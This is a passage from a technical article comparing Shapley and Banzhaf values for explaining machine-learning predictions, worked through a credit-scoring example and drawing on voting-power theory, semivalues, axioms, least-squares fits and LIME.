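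A weaker version of the objection still holds. The Banzhaf value is also the mean output with the feature minus the mean output without it, but the Shapley value does not equal the corresponding difference. Ruff and Pukelsheim show that two voters in the Shapley model have a correlation of 1/3, since a draw with many yes votes is likely to include both of them. For four features, their model draws a size from 0 to 4 and then a coalition of that size. Each other feature is present with probability 2/3 when A is present and 1/3 when A is absent. The mean score is 4.4 with A and about 1.17 without it. The difference of about 3.23 is far above A's Shapley value of 1.92 because it includes some of the effect of the other features. This is a reason to prefer the Banzhaf value when explaining a score as a comparison of two averages.

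### Roll calls

Voting theorists usually describe the random order as a roll call. A clerk calls the members one by one, and the pivotal member is the one whose vote settles the outcome. In the original version, every member votes yes, which critics found implausible as early as the 1950s. Kurz and Napel study a general version in which members may also vote no.

The board from the previous section has members with 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes and needs 6 votes to pass a motion. Suppose the clerk first calls the member with 3 votes, then the member with 4, and both vote no. Only 3 votes remain, so the motion fails whatever the others do. The member with 4 votes is pivotal, although she voted against the motion.

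Kurz and Napel prove that a member's chance of being pivotal equals her Shapley value for all voting rules if and only if the votes are exchangeable. Votes are exchangeable when the probability of a particular split depends only on the number of yes votes, not on who casts them. This condition holds when support is unanimous, and also when members vote independently with any shared probability of voting yes.

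Fair coin flips are one such case, so a roll call of members who vote by coin flip yields the Shapley value, not the Banzhaf value. The two values differ in when the member votes. Kurz (2018), in *Importance in Systems with Interval Decisions*, describes the Banzhaf index as how far a member can still move the outcome after all the others have announced their votes. On the board, the member with 4 votes decides the outcome in 5/12 of all roll calls, which is her Shapley value. If she always votes last, she can still decide it with probability 5/8, which is her Banzhaf value. Voting last is also a position in an order, so one can explain either value with or without an order.

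Kurz and Napel extend the roll call to games with any numerical values, so it can be applied to features. The analyst calls the features in random order and declares each one present or absent. A feature gets credit for what it adds to the features already declared present if she declares it present, or for what its removal takes away from the features not yet declared absent if she declares it absent.

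Suppose she calls B, C, A and D in that order, and declares B absent, C present, A absent and D present. Ruling out B loses no points, because A, C and D together still give 5. C adds nothing to the empty set. Ruling out A leaves only C and D, which give 0, so A gets credit for the 5 points lost. D adds nothing to C. The credits again add up to 5, and their average over all orders and all exchangeable declarations is the Shapley value.

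Suppose an analyst tries to make the roll call more realistic by declaring each feature present as often as it occurs among real applicants, which is 90 percent of the time for a steady income and 30 percent for savings. The declarations are then not exchangeable, so by the "only if" half of the theorem, the average credits will differ from the Shapley values for some models.

### One inclusion probability for all features

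Replacing the fair coins with biased ones gives a common formula for both values. Let each feature other than i be present with the same inclusion probability p, independently of the rest. Each coalition of size s has probability pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹. The expected change when i joins is the weighted Banzhaf value of i for that p.

For A, the empty coalition contributes a change of 3, the three coalitions of one feature contribute 3 each, and the coalition of C and D contributes 5. The expected change is

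3(1 − p)³ + 9p(1 − p)² + 5p²(1 − p)

which simplifies to 3 − 4p² + p³. At p = 1/2, it equals the Banzhaf value of 17/8. Averaging it over all p from 0 to 1 gives 3 − 4/3 + 1/4 = 23/12, the Shapley value. The other features follow the same pattern:

| Feature | p = 0 | p = 1/4 | p = 1/2 (Banzhaf) | p = 3/4 | p = 1 | Average over all p (Shapley) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean record | 3 | 2.77 | 2.125 | 1.17 | 0 | 1.92 |
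| B, steady income | 0 | 1.83 | 2.375 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.58 |
| C, savings | 0 | 0.89 | 1.125 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.75 |
| D, long stay | 0 | 0.89 | 1.125 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.75 |

At p = 0 all other features are absent, so a feature's score is the change it makes on its own. At p = 1 all other features are present, which gives the leave-one-out score. The table also shows that A and B switch ranks because A has the most effect when few other features are present, while B has no effect without savings or a long stay. A scores higher when p is below 3/7, B scores higher when p is between 3/7 and 1, and both score 0 at p = 1. The Banzhaf value uses p = 1/2, just above 3/7. The Shapley value averages over all p from 0 to 1, including the small values where A's lead is largest.

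The average over p equals the average over orders for any model, because both can be described with random arrival times. If each feature arrives at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1, all orders of arrival are equally likely. When feature i arrives at time p, each of the others has already arrived with probability p, so the expected credit of feature i is the weighted Banzhaf value for that p. Averaging over its arrival time gives the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value is the feature's expected credit if it always arrives at time 1/2.

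### Owen's multilinear extension

The features need not all have the same inclusion probability. In 1972 the game theorist Guillermo Owen extended v from sets of features to lists of probabilities. Leech (1989), in *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*, uses this multilinear extension to compare the two values. If feature j is present with probability xⱼ, independently of the others, the extension is the expected value of v:

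f(x) = Σ v(S) · Π xⱼ (for j in S) · Π (1 − xⱼ) (for j not in S)

The sum runs over all coalitions S, and the symbol Π denotes a product. If every xⱼ is 0 or 1, the formula simply returns v for the features whose probability is 1. Writing a, b, c and d for the four probabilities in the credit example, the expected score is

f = 3a + 5bc + 5bd − 3abc − 3abd + 2acd − 5bcd + abcd

No probability appears squared, so f is a straight line in each of them when the others stay fixed. Its slope in the direction of a is the expected score with A present minus the expected score with A absent. In other words, the derivative of f with respect to a feature's probability is the expected change when that feature joins. For A it is

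3 − 3bc − 3bd + 2cd + bcd

Setting b, c and d to 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value, 2.125. Setting all three to p gives 3 − 4p² + p³ again. The Banzhaf value is therefore the slope at the point where every probability is 1/2, and the Shapley value is the average slope along the diagonal where all the probabilities are equal.

### Independence and homogeneity

The mathematician Philip Straffin gave a behavioral account of this result in 1977 by treating the probabilities themselves as random. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2026) summarizes the two assumptions he compared. Under the independence assumption, each voter draws her own probability of voting yes from between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Her chance of being decisive then equals her Banzhaf index. Under the homogeneity assumption, all voters share a single probability drawn in the same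 way, and her chance of being decisive equals her Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value of a voting game.

The two assumptions give different averages for A's derivative. If b, c and d are independent draws, the average of bc is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the average of bcd is 1/8. If they are one shared number p, the average of p² is 1/3 and the average of p³ is 1/4. The derivative then averages 3 − 1 − 1 + 2/3 + 1/4 = 23/12, compared with 17/8 under independence. For the general case, Leech uses the integral of pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. It equals s! (n − s − 1)! / n!, so the shared probability gives the Shapley weights without counting orders.

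Leech's main point is that Straffin assumed more than the Banzhaf index requires. The probabilities must be independent and average 1/2, but their distributions can otherwise differ freely. In the credit example, B's probability could be fixed at 1/2, C's could be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and D's could be drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A's expected change would still be 2.125, because each product in the derivative contains a given probability at most once, so its average depends only on the probabilities' means.

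Leech argues that the Shapley–Shubik index requires the whole distribution to be uniform, and therefore rests on much stronger assumptions. He is right if a single distribution has to work for any number of players. For a fixed number of players, a distribution that isn't uniform can also work. With four features, the weighted Banzhaf value is a polynomial of degree three at most, and the Shapley value equals the plain average of its values at two points, p ≈ 0.211 and p ≈ 0.789. For A, these values are about 2.831 and 1.003, and their average is 1.917.

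Which assumption is more plausible depends on the voters. Petróczy and Csató interpret the shared p as how acceptable a proposal is, since some proposals attract almost everyone, some are unreasonable, and others are controversial. They choose the Shapley–Shubik index for the Council of the European Union because support from some countries makes support from others more likely. Felsenthal and Machover object that homogeneity treats voters as clones, which builds information about their behavior into a measure that should reflect only the voting rule.

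Neither argument applies directly to features, because the analyst decides which features are present. Here p describes how complete the input is before she adds the feature. Fair coins mostly produce half-complete inputs, while a shared random p gives equal weight to sparse, half-complete and nearly complete ones. A correlation between income and savings in the data is not by itself a reason to prefer the shared p, because the shared p correlates the presence of every pair of features equally.

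### Semivalues

The uniform distribution is only one way of averaging over p. A semivalue is the average of the weighted Banzhaf values over any chosen distribution of p. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, a paper on ranking features in decision trees, write its weight for a coalition of size s as the average of pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹ over that distribution. Here is how the rules discussed so far fit the definition:

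| Distribution of p | Resulting score |
|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | Banzhaf value |
| Always some other fixed number | Weighted Banzhaf value |
| Always 1 | Leave-one-out score |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Shapley value |
| A beta distribution | Beta Shapley value |

The beta distributions are a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 that includes the uniform distribution. An analyst can use one to favor small or large coalitions without fixing a single p.

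Semivalues belong to a larger family that Li and colleagues call probabilistic values, which can use any non-negative weights that depend only on a coalition's size and add up to 1 over all coalitions. For example, an analyst with four features could average the changes over the three coalitions of size 1 and ignore the rest. No distribution of p produces this rule, because any p strictly between 0 and 1 gives some weight to every size, while p = 0 gives weight only to the empty coalition and p = 1 only to the full one.

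Li and colleagues note that earlier experiments found no single probabilistic value that ranks features best in every case. The Banzhaf value, the Shapley value and every other probabilistic value can be described as the expected change when a feature is added, so that description is not enough to choose between them either. They differ in the probabilities they assign to coalitions.

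## Influence or share: should the scores add up to the prediction?

In the credit example, the Shapley values add up to 5, the difference in points between the applicant and the baseline, while the Banzhaf values add up to 6.75. Whether the Banzhaf total is a fault depends on what a score is supposed to measure. Voting theorists argued about this long before anyone scored the features of a model.

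### Influence over a decision or share of a prize

The sociologist James Coleman raised the issue in 1971, as Felsenthal and Machover recount. Shapley had devised his value for games in which players divide a gain. To apply it to committees, he and Shubik set the total gain at 1. Coleman objected that the usual problem in a committee isn't a "division of the spoils among the winners". A committee passes a bill or rejects it, and the winners cannot split the consequences among themselves. A member needs to know how far she can control the decision.

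Felsenthal and Machover later named the two ideas I-power and P-power. I-power is a voter's potential influence over whether the committee adopts or blocks a proposal. P-power is the voter's expected share of a fixed prize that only the winning side receives. They consider the Banzhaf measure the right formalization of I-power and the Shapley–Shubik index an attempt to formalize P-power.

Unlike shares of a prize, influences need not add up to a fixed total. A voter's Banzhaf value is her chance of being decisive, and Felsenthal and Machover note that several voters can be decisive at once. For example, the board whose members have 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes needs 6 to pass a motion. If only the members with 4 and 3 votes say yes, the motion passes, and either of them could defeat it by switching to no. Adding the members' chances of being decisive therefore counts this vote twice. The four chances,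 5/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, add up to 1.5, which is the average number of decisive members per vote.

Some political scientists thought the double counting was an error. In the 1970s, Michael Laver argued that two parties that can each bring down a coalition should share the credit for it. R. J. Johnston then proposed an index that splits one point among all the decisive members of each winning coalition. Felsenthal and Machover thought this spoiled a good measure of influence by adding a rule for dividing prizes.

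A fixed total also hides differences between voting rules. In a committee of three, the Shapley–Shubik index gives each member 1/3 whether the committee decides by majority or unanimously, but each member's chance of being decisive is 1/2 under majority rule and 1/4 under unanimity.

The pairing of Banzhaf with influence and Shapley with shares is looser than it looks. Haimanko (2025), in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*, derives that index without assuming that the scores add up to 1. His main condition is that a voter's power should, at least in some games, equal the average of her powers after one voter drops out. This is a reasonable requirement for a measure of influence, and the scores then turn out to add up to 1.

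Shapley values obey a related formula. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its leave-one-out score and its Shapley values when each of the other features is removed in turn. In the four-feature credit example, the clean record (A) has a leave-one-out score of 0 and Shapley values of 3.67 without B, 2 without C and 2 without D. The average of these four numbers is 1.92, A's Shapley value in the full model. The same calculation with Banzhaf values gives 2, but A's Banzhaf value is 2.125.

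### From voters to features

Coleman, Felsenthal and Machover wrote about voting, so applying their distinction to prediction models is an inference. Features don't win or receive anything, which counts against treating a prediction as a prize. On the other hand, v(N) − v(∅) is a definite number of points or dollars, so an analyst can divide it among the features, whereas a legislative bill can't be divided among voters.

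Karczmarz and colleagues treat a feature's score as its voting power over the model's decision, and note that people who study voting power don't insist on efficiency, unlike people who share out costs. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, considers most debates about which index is "better" futile and compares indices to maps that show different aspects of the same place. For a model, "How strongly does steady income affect the score?" is a question about influence, while "How many of these 5 points come from steady income?" is a question about shares, and only the answers to the second kind of question have to add up.

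### The axioms of the two values

In this literature, an axiom is a condition that a scoring rule should satisfy for every value function. In the table, σᵢ(v) is the score of feature i, and vᵢⱼ is the game in which features i and j are merged into one feature, so they are present or absent together.

| Axiom | Condition | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null player | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then σᵢ(v) = 0 | Yes | Yes |
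| Symmetry | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then σᵢ(v) = σⱼ(v) | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | σᵢ(av + bw) = aσᵢ(v) + bσᵢ(w) for any numbers a and b | Yes | Yes |
| Efficiency | Σ σᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅) | Yes | No |
| 2-efficiency | σᵢ(v) + σⱼ(v) = σᵢⱼ(vᵢⱼ) | No | Yes |

Dubey and Shapley characterized the Banzhaf index for votes in 1979. In place of efficiency, they required the scores, as plain counts, to add up to the total number of swings in the game. This condition identifies the index but nearly restates its definition. In 1988 Ehud Lehrer replaced it with 2-efficiency, a property of the rule that a user might care about for its own sake.

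A short derivation shows how much one axiom can matter. It uses a block of t features that adds 1 point to the output if all t are present and nothing otherwise. All other features score 0 by the null player axiom, and the t features in the block have the same score, x(t), by symmetry.

Efficiency requires t · x(t) = 1, so each feature gets 1/t. With 2-efficiency, merging two features of the block leaves a block of t − 1, so 2 · x(t) = x(t − 1). Each additional feature therefore halves the score. The starting point is x(1) = 1, which takes a slightly stronger version of the null player axiom: a feature that always adds the same amount receives that amount. The scores are then as follows:

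| Features in the block | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf value of each | Sum of Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

Any value function is a weighted sum of these blocks plus a constant, so linearity determines all the other scores. In the credit example, the weights are the coefficients of the multilinear extension.

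These weights explain the total of 6.75. The blocks of one or two features (A, BC and BD) have a combined weight of 3 + 5 + 5 = 13, all of which is included in both the Shapley and Banzhaf values. The four blocks of three features have a combined weight of −3 − 3 + 2 − 5 = −9, of which the Banzhaf values include three quarters, or −6.75. The block of four has a weight of 1, of which they include half. The Banzhaf values therefore add up to 13 − 6.75 + 0.5 = 6.75, compared with 13 − 9 + 1 = 5 for the Shapley values. If a model never combines more than two features at a time, the two rules give identical scores and the Banzhaf values add up as well.

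Analysts face the same choice between the two axioms when they score groups of features for their joint effect. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) recommends the Banzhaf interaction index, which it bases on a generalized form of 2-efficiency. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that this index fails efficiency even when it scores only single features.

### Ten copies of one feature

The difference is largest when features duplicate each other. Suppose a model returns 1 if at least one of its k features is present and 0 otherwise. A feature then changes the output only if it joins the empty coalition. The Shapley weight of that coalition is 0! (k − 1)! / k! = 1/k, and its Banzhaf weight is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹.

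| Interchangeable features | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf value of each | Sum of Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

When an output depends only on ten copies of a feature, the copies' Banzhaf values add up to only 2 percent of that output. The values are correct as measures of influence. If a coin flip decides whether to include each of the other nine copies, all nine are left out only once in 512 draws on average, so adding the tenth almost never changes the output.

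These scores match those for a block in which all k features are necessary, so neither value can distinguish ten features that are each sufficient from ten that are all required. The leave-one-out score differs between the two cases, since it is 0 for each feature in the first and 1 in the second.

*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) derives the same two formulas for training examples. The derivation assumes that the data fall into clusters and that a single example teaches the model all it can learn from a cluster. Examples in large clusters then get low scores, so discarding the lowest-scoring examples first may remove a whole cluster. On the CIFAR10 image dataset, discarding by Banzhaf value worked better than discarding at random until about half of the data was gone. After that, values estimated from 10,000 trained models did much worse than random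 removal, although less precise estimates from 1,000 models remained slightly better than random.

An analyst who prunes features faces the same risk. Ten copies that score 0.002 each rank below a feature that always adds 0.01, but removing all ten loses their entire effect. She can avoid this by removing one feature at a time and recomputing the scores. Each time she removes a copy, the scores of the remaining copies double, until the last one scores 1.

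In a model with other features, copying also affects their scores. Suppose the credit file contains the clean record twice, and either copy is enough:

| Feature | Shapley, one copy of A | Shapley, two copies | Banzhaf, one copy of A | Banzhaf, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all copies together | 1.92 | 2.43 | 2.125 | 2.125 |
| B, steady income | 1.58 | 1.13 | 2.375 | 1.69 |
| C, savings | 0.75 | 0.72 | 1.125 | 1.06 |
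| D, long stay | 0.75 | 0.72 | 1.125 | 1.06 |

Entering the clean record twice raises its total Shapley score by half a point and lowers the other features' total by the same amount. Its Banzhaf total stays the same, as 2-efficiency requires, although a third copy would reduce it to 1.59. Steady income loses points under both rules because coalitions now more often contain at least one copy of the clean record.

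### Merging two features

Merging is the reverse of copying. With three interchangeable features x, y and z, we can treat x and y as one feature:

| | Shapley, separate | Shapley, x and y merged | Banzhaf, separate | Banzhaf, x and y merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y together | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| z | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The merger preserves the pair's Banzhaf sum but lowers its Shapley sum from 2/3 to 1/2. To see why the Banzhaf sum is stable in general, take any coalition S of the other features. When i joins, j is absent half the time and present half the time, and the same is true with the roles reversed. The average contributions of i and j to S therefore add up to

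½[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] + ½[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})] + ½[v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] + ½[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i})]

The terms with only one of the two features cancel, which leaves v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S), the contribution of the merged feature. They cancel because each feature is included with probability 1/2. With any other inclusion probability p, the two weights of 1/2 become p and 1 − p, and the terms generally don't cancel.

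The axiom constrains only the score of the merged pair. Merging x and y raises the third feature's score from 1/4 to 1/2, because x and y are then both absent in half of the draws instead of a quarter. The axiom also covers only one merger at a time. Merging all three features gives a score of 1, while their separate Banzhaf values add up to 3/4.

Merging matters in practice because of one-hot encoding, which turns a category such as housing into separate yes/no columns for "owns", "rents" and "lives with family". Suppose a model refuses an applicant only if the "rents" column is 1, the "owns" column is 0 and her income is low. The applicant owns her home and has a high income, and the baseline is a renter with a low income. Any one of the three differences is enough for approval, so the table above applies, with the two housing columns as x and y and income as z. Income has a Banzhaf value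 of 1/4 if the analyst scores the housing columns separately and 1/2 if the analyst merges them. Its Shapley value rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The model is the same in both cases, but scoring the columns separately includes impossible applicants in the calculation, such as one who both owns and rents.

With a fixed baseline, at most two housing columns can differ between the applicant and the baseline, the one for her category and the one for the baseline's. The other columns score 0, so by 2-efficiency the Banzhaf values of the columns always add up to the value of housing as a single feature, however many categories there are. The same holds for the marginal average, because it is an average of fixed-baseline games. It can fail for the conditional and path-dependent averages, where three or more columns may matter at once. Shapley values need not add up this way even with a fixed baseline.

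Naudot and colleagues warn that scores from different groupings are not directly comparable, since each grouping defines a new game. A bank that compares the importance of income in two models should therefore encode housing the same way in both.

### The case for efficiency

Karczmarz and colleagues quote an earlier paper that calls efficiency "a sanity check that the attribution method is somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". According to that paper, efficiency is clearly desirable when people use the model's output as a number, as with an insurance premium estimated from credit data.

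If an insurer's base premium is $600 and it charges a customer $1,000, she is entitled to ask where the extra $400 comes from. Suppose any one of ten near-identical records of late payment is enough to trigger the whole surcharge. Shapley values assign $40 to each record. Banzhaf values assign 78 cents to each, or less than $8 in total, which leaves more than $392 unexplained. In the credit example, the applicant's Banzhaf values instead add up to 1.75 points too many.

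Efficiency also provides a check on the calculation, because if the scores don't add up to the known total, the calculation contains a mistake. It lets an insurer average the scores over all its customers to get an exact breakdown of its average surcharge. It also guarantees that at least one feature has a nonzero score whenever the prediction differs from the baseline. Banzhaf values can all be zero in that case, as in the earlier example of a model that returns 1 for an odd number of features.

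Defenders of Banzhaf values reply that many uses of attribution don't require scores that add up to the prediction. A lender who has to name the main factors behind a refusal needs only a ranking, and an auditor who asks whether gender affects a decision needs only a measure of influence. Medical researchers likewise don't expect the main effects in a factorial trial to add up to the difference in outcomes between patients who receive every treatment and patients who receive none.

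Efficiency is also a weak requirement, because it constrains only the total. Giving each of the four credit features 1.25 points would satisfy it, as would many other arbitrary divisions. The clean record has a leave-one-out score of 0, and its Shapley value of 1.92 points depends on symmetry and the other axioms as well as efficiency. When several features produce an effect together, nothing in the model determines how much of it belongs to each, so any division follows a convention.

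An insurer that itemizes a premium should still use Shapley values or another rule whose scores add up to the total. The customer has to pay the total, so an account that omits 98 percent of it is useless to her, however well it measures influence. The case for efficiency is weak when the goal is to rank features or test whether one has any influence.

### Rescaling Banzhaf values to the right sum

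An obvious compromise is to multiply all Banzhaf values by the same factor so that they add up:

rescaled βᵢ = βᵢ · [v(N) − v(∅)] / Σ βⱼ

In the credit example, the scaling factor is 5/6.75, or about 0.74. After rescaling, the clean record gets 1.57 points, steady income 1.76, and savings and a long stay 0.83 each. The ranking stays the same, but the expected change in the score when an applicant gains a clean record is still 2.125 points, not 1.57. The rescaled number is the feature's share of the total influence, converted into points.

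Voting theorists have long rescaled in this way, usually to a total of 1, although Dubey and Shapley warned that the step is "not as innocent as it seems". Felsenthal and Machover illustrate the problem with two voting rules, restated here as models. The first returns 1 if A, B and C are all present and ignores D. The second returns 1 if at least three of the four features are present. A has more influence in the second model, where its Banzhaf value is 3/8 rather than 1/4. But its rescaled value falls from 1/3 to 1/4, because D now has influence too.

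The same confusion has arisen over the Council of the European Union. Two critics of power indices observed that four Mediterranean countries had a combined rescaled index of about 0.32, but would have only 0.25 if they voted as a bloc. They asked why governments would ever give up power. Felsenthal and Machover replied that the countries' influence would grow. Before rescaling, the four values added up to 0.325, and the bloc's value would be 0.355. The bloc's share would be smaller because other countries would gain influence as well.

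Rescaling also breaks linearity, since each model has its own scaling factor. Suppose one tree returns 1 if any of the features x, y and z is present, and a second returns 1 if x is present. Rescaling each tree separately and adding the results gives x a score of 1/3 + 1 = 1.33. Rescaling the combined Banzhaf values of the two trees gives it 1.43. An analyst must therefore add up the raw values of all the trees in an ensemble before rescaling. The rescaled scores also lack 2-efficiency, because in the example with three interchangeable features they equal the Shapley values both before and after the merger.

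For some models, rescaling the Banzhaf values to match the prediction fails. If the values add up to 0 but the prediction differs from the baseline, no factor can make them match. If the sum of the values and the prediction minus the baseline have opposite signs, rescaling changes the sign of every score. Take three features and an output of 2 when exactly one is present, 1 when all three are, and 0 otherwise. Each feature has a Banzhaf value of −1/4, because adding it lowers the output by 1/4 on average. The baseline is 0 and the full prediction is 1, so the factor is −4/3 and each rescaled score is +1/3, as if each feature raised the output on average.

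Raw Banzhaf values have a meaningful total even without rescaling. It equals the change in output from no features to all features in the linear model that best fits the outputs of all coalitions.

### Early influence measures in machine learning

Early machine-learning work on Banzhaf values mostly left efficiency out without arguing against it. *Banzhaf Random Forests* (2015) uses the Banzhaf index to select features while building decision trees, which depends on comparing scores.

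In the same year, Datta and colleagues derived a measure from axioms. They kept the null player axiom and a strong form of symmetry, and added a condition on how scores combine when new data arrive. If an analyst holds the positive cases fixed and splits the negative cases into two batches, a feature's influence on the two batches must add up to its influence on the whole. The same must hold when the positive cases are split and the negative cases are held fixed. These conditions determine the measure only up to a constant factor, so they don't set what the scores should add up to. For Google's advertising, Datta and colleagues reported influences of 0.124 for gender, 0.120 for age and 0.141 for language, and concluded from comparing these that no single feature dominated.

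In *Feature importance scores and lossless feature pruning using Banzhaf power indices*, Kulynych and Troncoso (2017) use scores to find features that can be dropped, so all that matters is whether a score is exactly zero. Their index is the proportion of all possible inputs for which switching a yes/no feature changes the classification, in either direction. If it is 0, dropping the feature doesn't change the classification of any input. An ordinary Banzhaf value of 0 doesn't guarantee this, because changes in opposite directions may have canceled out.

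Kulynych and Troncoso tested the index on heart scans from 267 patients, each described by 22 yes/no features, few enough to check every combination. For a small neural network, the exact indices closely resembled the average size of the model's gradients, a common measure of sensitivity that takes less computation. They also defend weighting all inputs equally, because someone trying to fool a classifier can submit unusual inputs, and a measure restricted to typical data may miss the features that an attacker would exploit.

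*Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2017) proposes six axioms, none of which is efficiency. One requires that if a model rejected a loan applicant because of her age, finding older applicants whom it also rejected strengthens that explanation. Another requires every feature's average influence to be zero when the labels are random. The resulting family of measures uses only labeled data, without running the model on new inputs. In a cooperative game, summing one of these measures over all coalitions that lack a given player gives that player's Banzhaf value times a constant.

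Sliwinski and colleagues say they don't believe in a single correct set of axioms. They applied their measure to the Chicago police's list of people at risk of being involved in a shooting. For one person with a risk score of 346, the influences range from −66 for age to +45 for the year of last contact with the police. The fourteen influences add up to about 60, but this total has no meaning in their method.

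## Banzhaf values as the slopes of a fitted linear model

The Banzhaf total of 6.75 points in the credit example is easier to interpret if we treat attribution as fitting a linear model to v. Such a model starts from a constant and adds a fixed number of points for each feature that is present. The features interact, so no linear model reproduces the credit score exactly, but the Banzhaf values are the slopes of the one that comes closest over the 16 coalitions.

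### The least-squares proof

Let zᵢ be +1/2 if feature i is present and −1/2 if it is absent. The linear model is

ℓ(S) = c + Σ xᵢzᵢ

so adding feature i raises ℓ by xᵢ. Least squares chooses c and the slopes xᵢ to minimize the sum of (v(S) − ℓ(S))² over all 2ⁿ coalitions, with equal weight for each. Liu and colleagues prove that the slopes equal the Banzhaf values. With a constant added, their proof has three steps:

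1. For two different features i and j, the product zᵢzⱼ is +1/4 in half of the coalitions and −1/4 in the other half, so it adds up to 0. Each zᵢ also adds up to 0 on its own. Least squares can therefore find each slope separately, as xᵢ = Σ zᵢv(S) / Σ zᵢ².
2. The denominator is 2ⁿ × 1/4 = 2ⁿ⁻².
3. The numerator is half the total of v over the coalitions with i, minus half the total over those without i. Dividing by 2ⁿ⁻² gives the difference between the two totals divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is the Banzhaf value.

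For the clean record (A), the two totals are 32 and 15, so the numerator is 8.5, the denominator is 4 and the slope is 2.125. The constant c is the mean of all 16 scores, about 2.94.

In *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (1992), Hammer and Holzman proved this regression result for any function that assigns a real number to each coalition. Only their corollary about the Banzhaf power index is limited to votes. Liu and colleagues say they know of no earlier work on this regression, and they understate the 1992 theorem by describing it as covering only functions that take the values 0 and 1 and never fall as players join. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), a paper on sampling methods, credits Hammer and Holzman with the regression formulation.

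Their argument is also shorter. The best line must have the same average as v both over the coalitions that contain i and over those that don't. Otherwise, a small change to the constant or the slope would improve the fit. The difference between these two averages is the line's slope. Hammer and Holzman trace the yes/no case to a 1961 paper on switching circuits by R. P. Coleman (not the sociologist James Coleman).

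### Where the line misses

The following table compares the credit score with the fitted line, averaged over coalitions of each size:

| Features present | Number of coalitions | Average score | Average on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.17 | 2.94 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.63 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 6.31 |

Most of the rise in the score happens between one and three features. Fourteen of the 16 coalitions have one to three features, so they largely determine the line, which misses the score at both ends. The line rises by 6.75 points from the empty set to the full set, while the score rises by 5. The Banzhaf values therefore sum to 6.75, the amount the score would rise from the empty set to the full set if it kept the average slope of the fit throughout.

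The ten copies of one feature are an extreme case. The output is 1 for every coalition except the empty one, so the fitted line is almost flat, rising only from 0.99 at the empty coalition to 1.01 at the full one. This is why the copies' Banzhaf values have such a small sum.

Hammer and Holzman also find the best-fitting linear model that matches the true values with no features and with all of them. Its slopes are the Banzhaf values plus the same correction for every feature, here (5 − 6.75)/4 = −0.44 points. The clean record gets 1.69, steady income (B) 1.94, and savings (C) and a long stay (D) 0.69 each. Unlike rescaling, this correction works even if the Banzhaf values add up to zero. But it also gives nonzero scores to features that do nothing. If the credit file had a fifth column that the model ignored, that column would score −0.35.

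A 1985 theorem by Abraham Charnes and colleagues describes Shapley values in a similar way. They are also the slopes of a linear model that must match the original output exactly for the empty and full coalitions, but the fit weights the other coalitions by size. With four features, each coalition of one or three counts twice as much as each coalition of two.

In the credit example, the Banzhaf line accounts for about 70 percent of the variance of the 16 scores. The rest comes from interactions, which no set of four slopes can represent. Li and colleagues show how this affects feature selection. Suppose an analyst wants the set S of k features that maximizes v(S) minus the value of all the remaining features. If she takes the top k by Banzhaf value, or by any other probabilistic value, she solves the problem for a weighted linear fit instead of for v. For k = 2 this works in the credit example,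 since A and B score 3 together and the other two score 0. For k = 1 she would pick steady income, which scores 0 alone while the other three features score 5. The clean record is a better choice because it scores 3 alone, while the other three features again score 5.

### LIME and randomly masked images

Several popular explanation methods hide random parts of an input, run the model on each altered version, and fit a linear model to the outputs. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, dates from 2016 and is perhaps the best known. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, analyze its version for images, which works as follows:

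1. Divide the image into superpixels, small patches of similar color.
2. Flip a fair coin for each superpixel, and replace those that come up tails with their average color.
3. Run the model on the altered image, and repeat, by default 1,000 times.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to altered images that keep more of the original.

The bandwidth setting controls how quickly the weights fall as more superpixels are removed. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that with a very large bandwidth and many samples, a superpixel's coefficient approaches twice the difference between the mean output when it is present and the overall mean. The overall mean is halfway between the means with and without the superpixel, so the limit is the difference between those two means. This is the Banzhaf value, although they don't use the name.

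LIME's coefficients therefore equal Banzhaf values if the masks come from independent fair coin flips, every mask has the same weight, the fit uses no penalty or preliminary feature selection, and the sample is large enough. The value function is then the model's output when each missing superpixel is replaced with its average color. Garreau and Mardaoui warn that an important superpixel may score near zero when its average color resembles the original patch.

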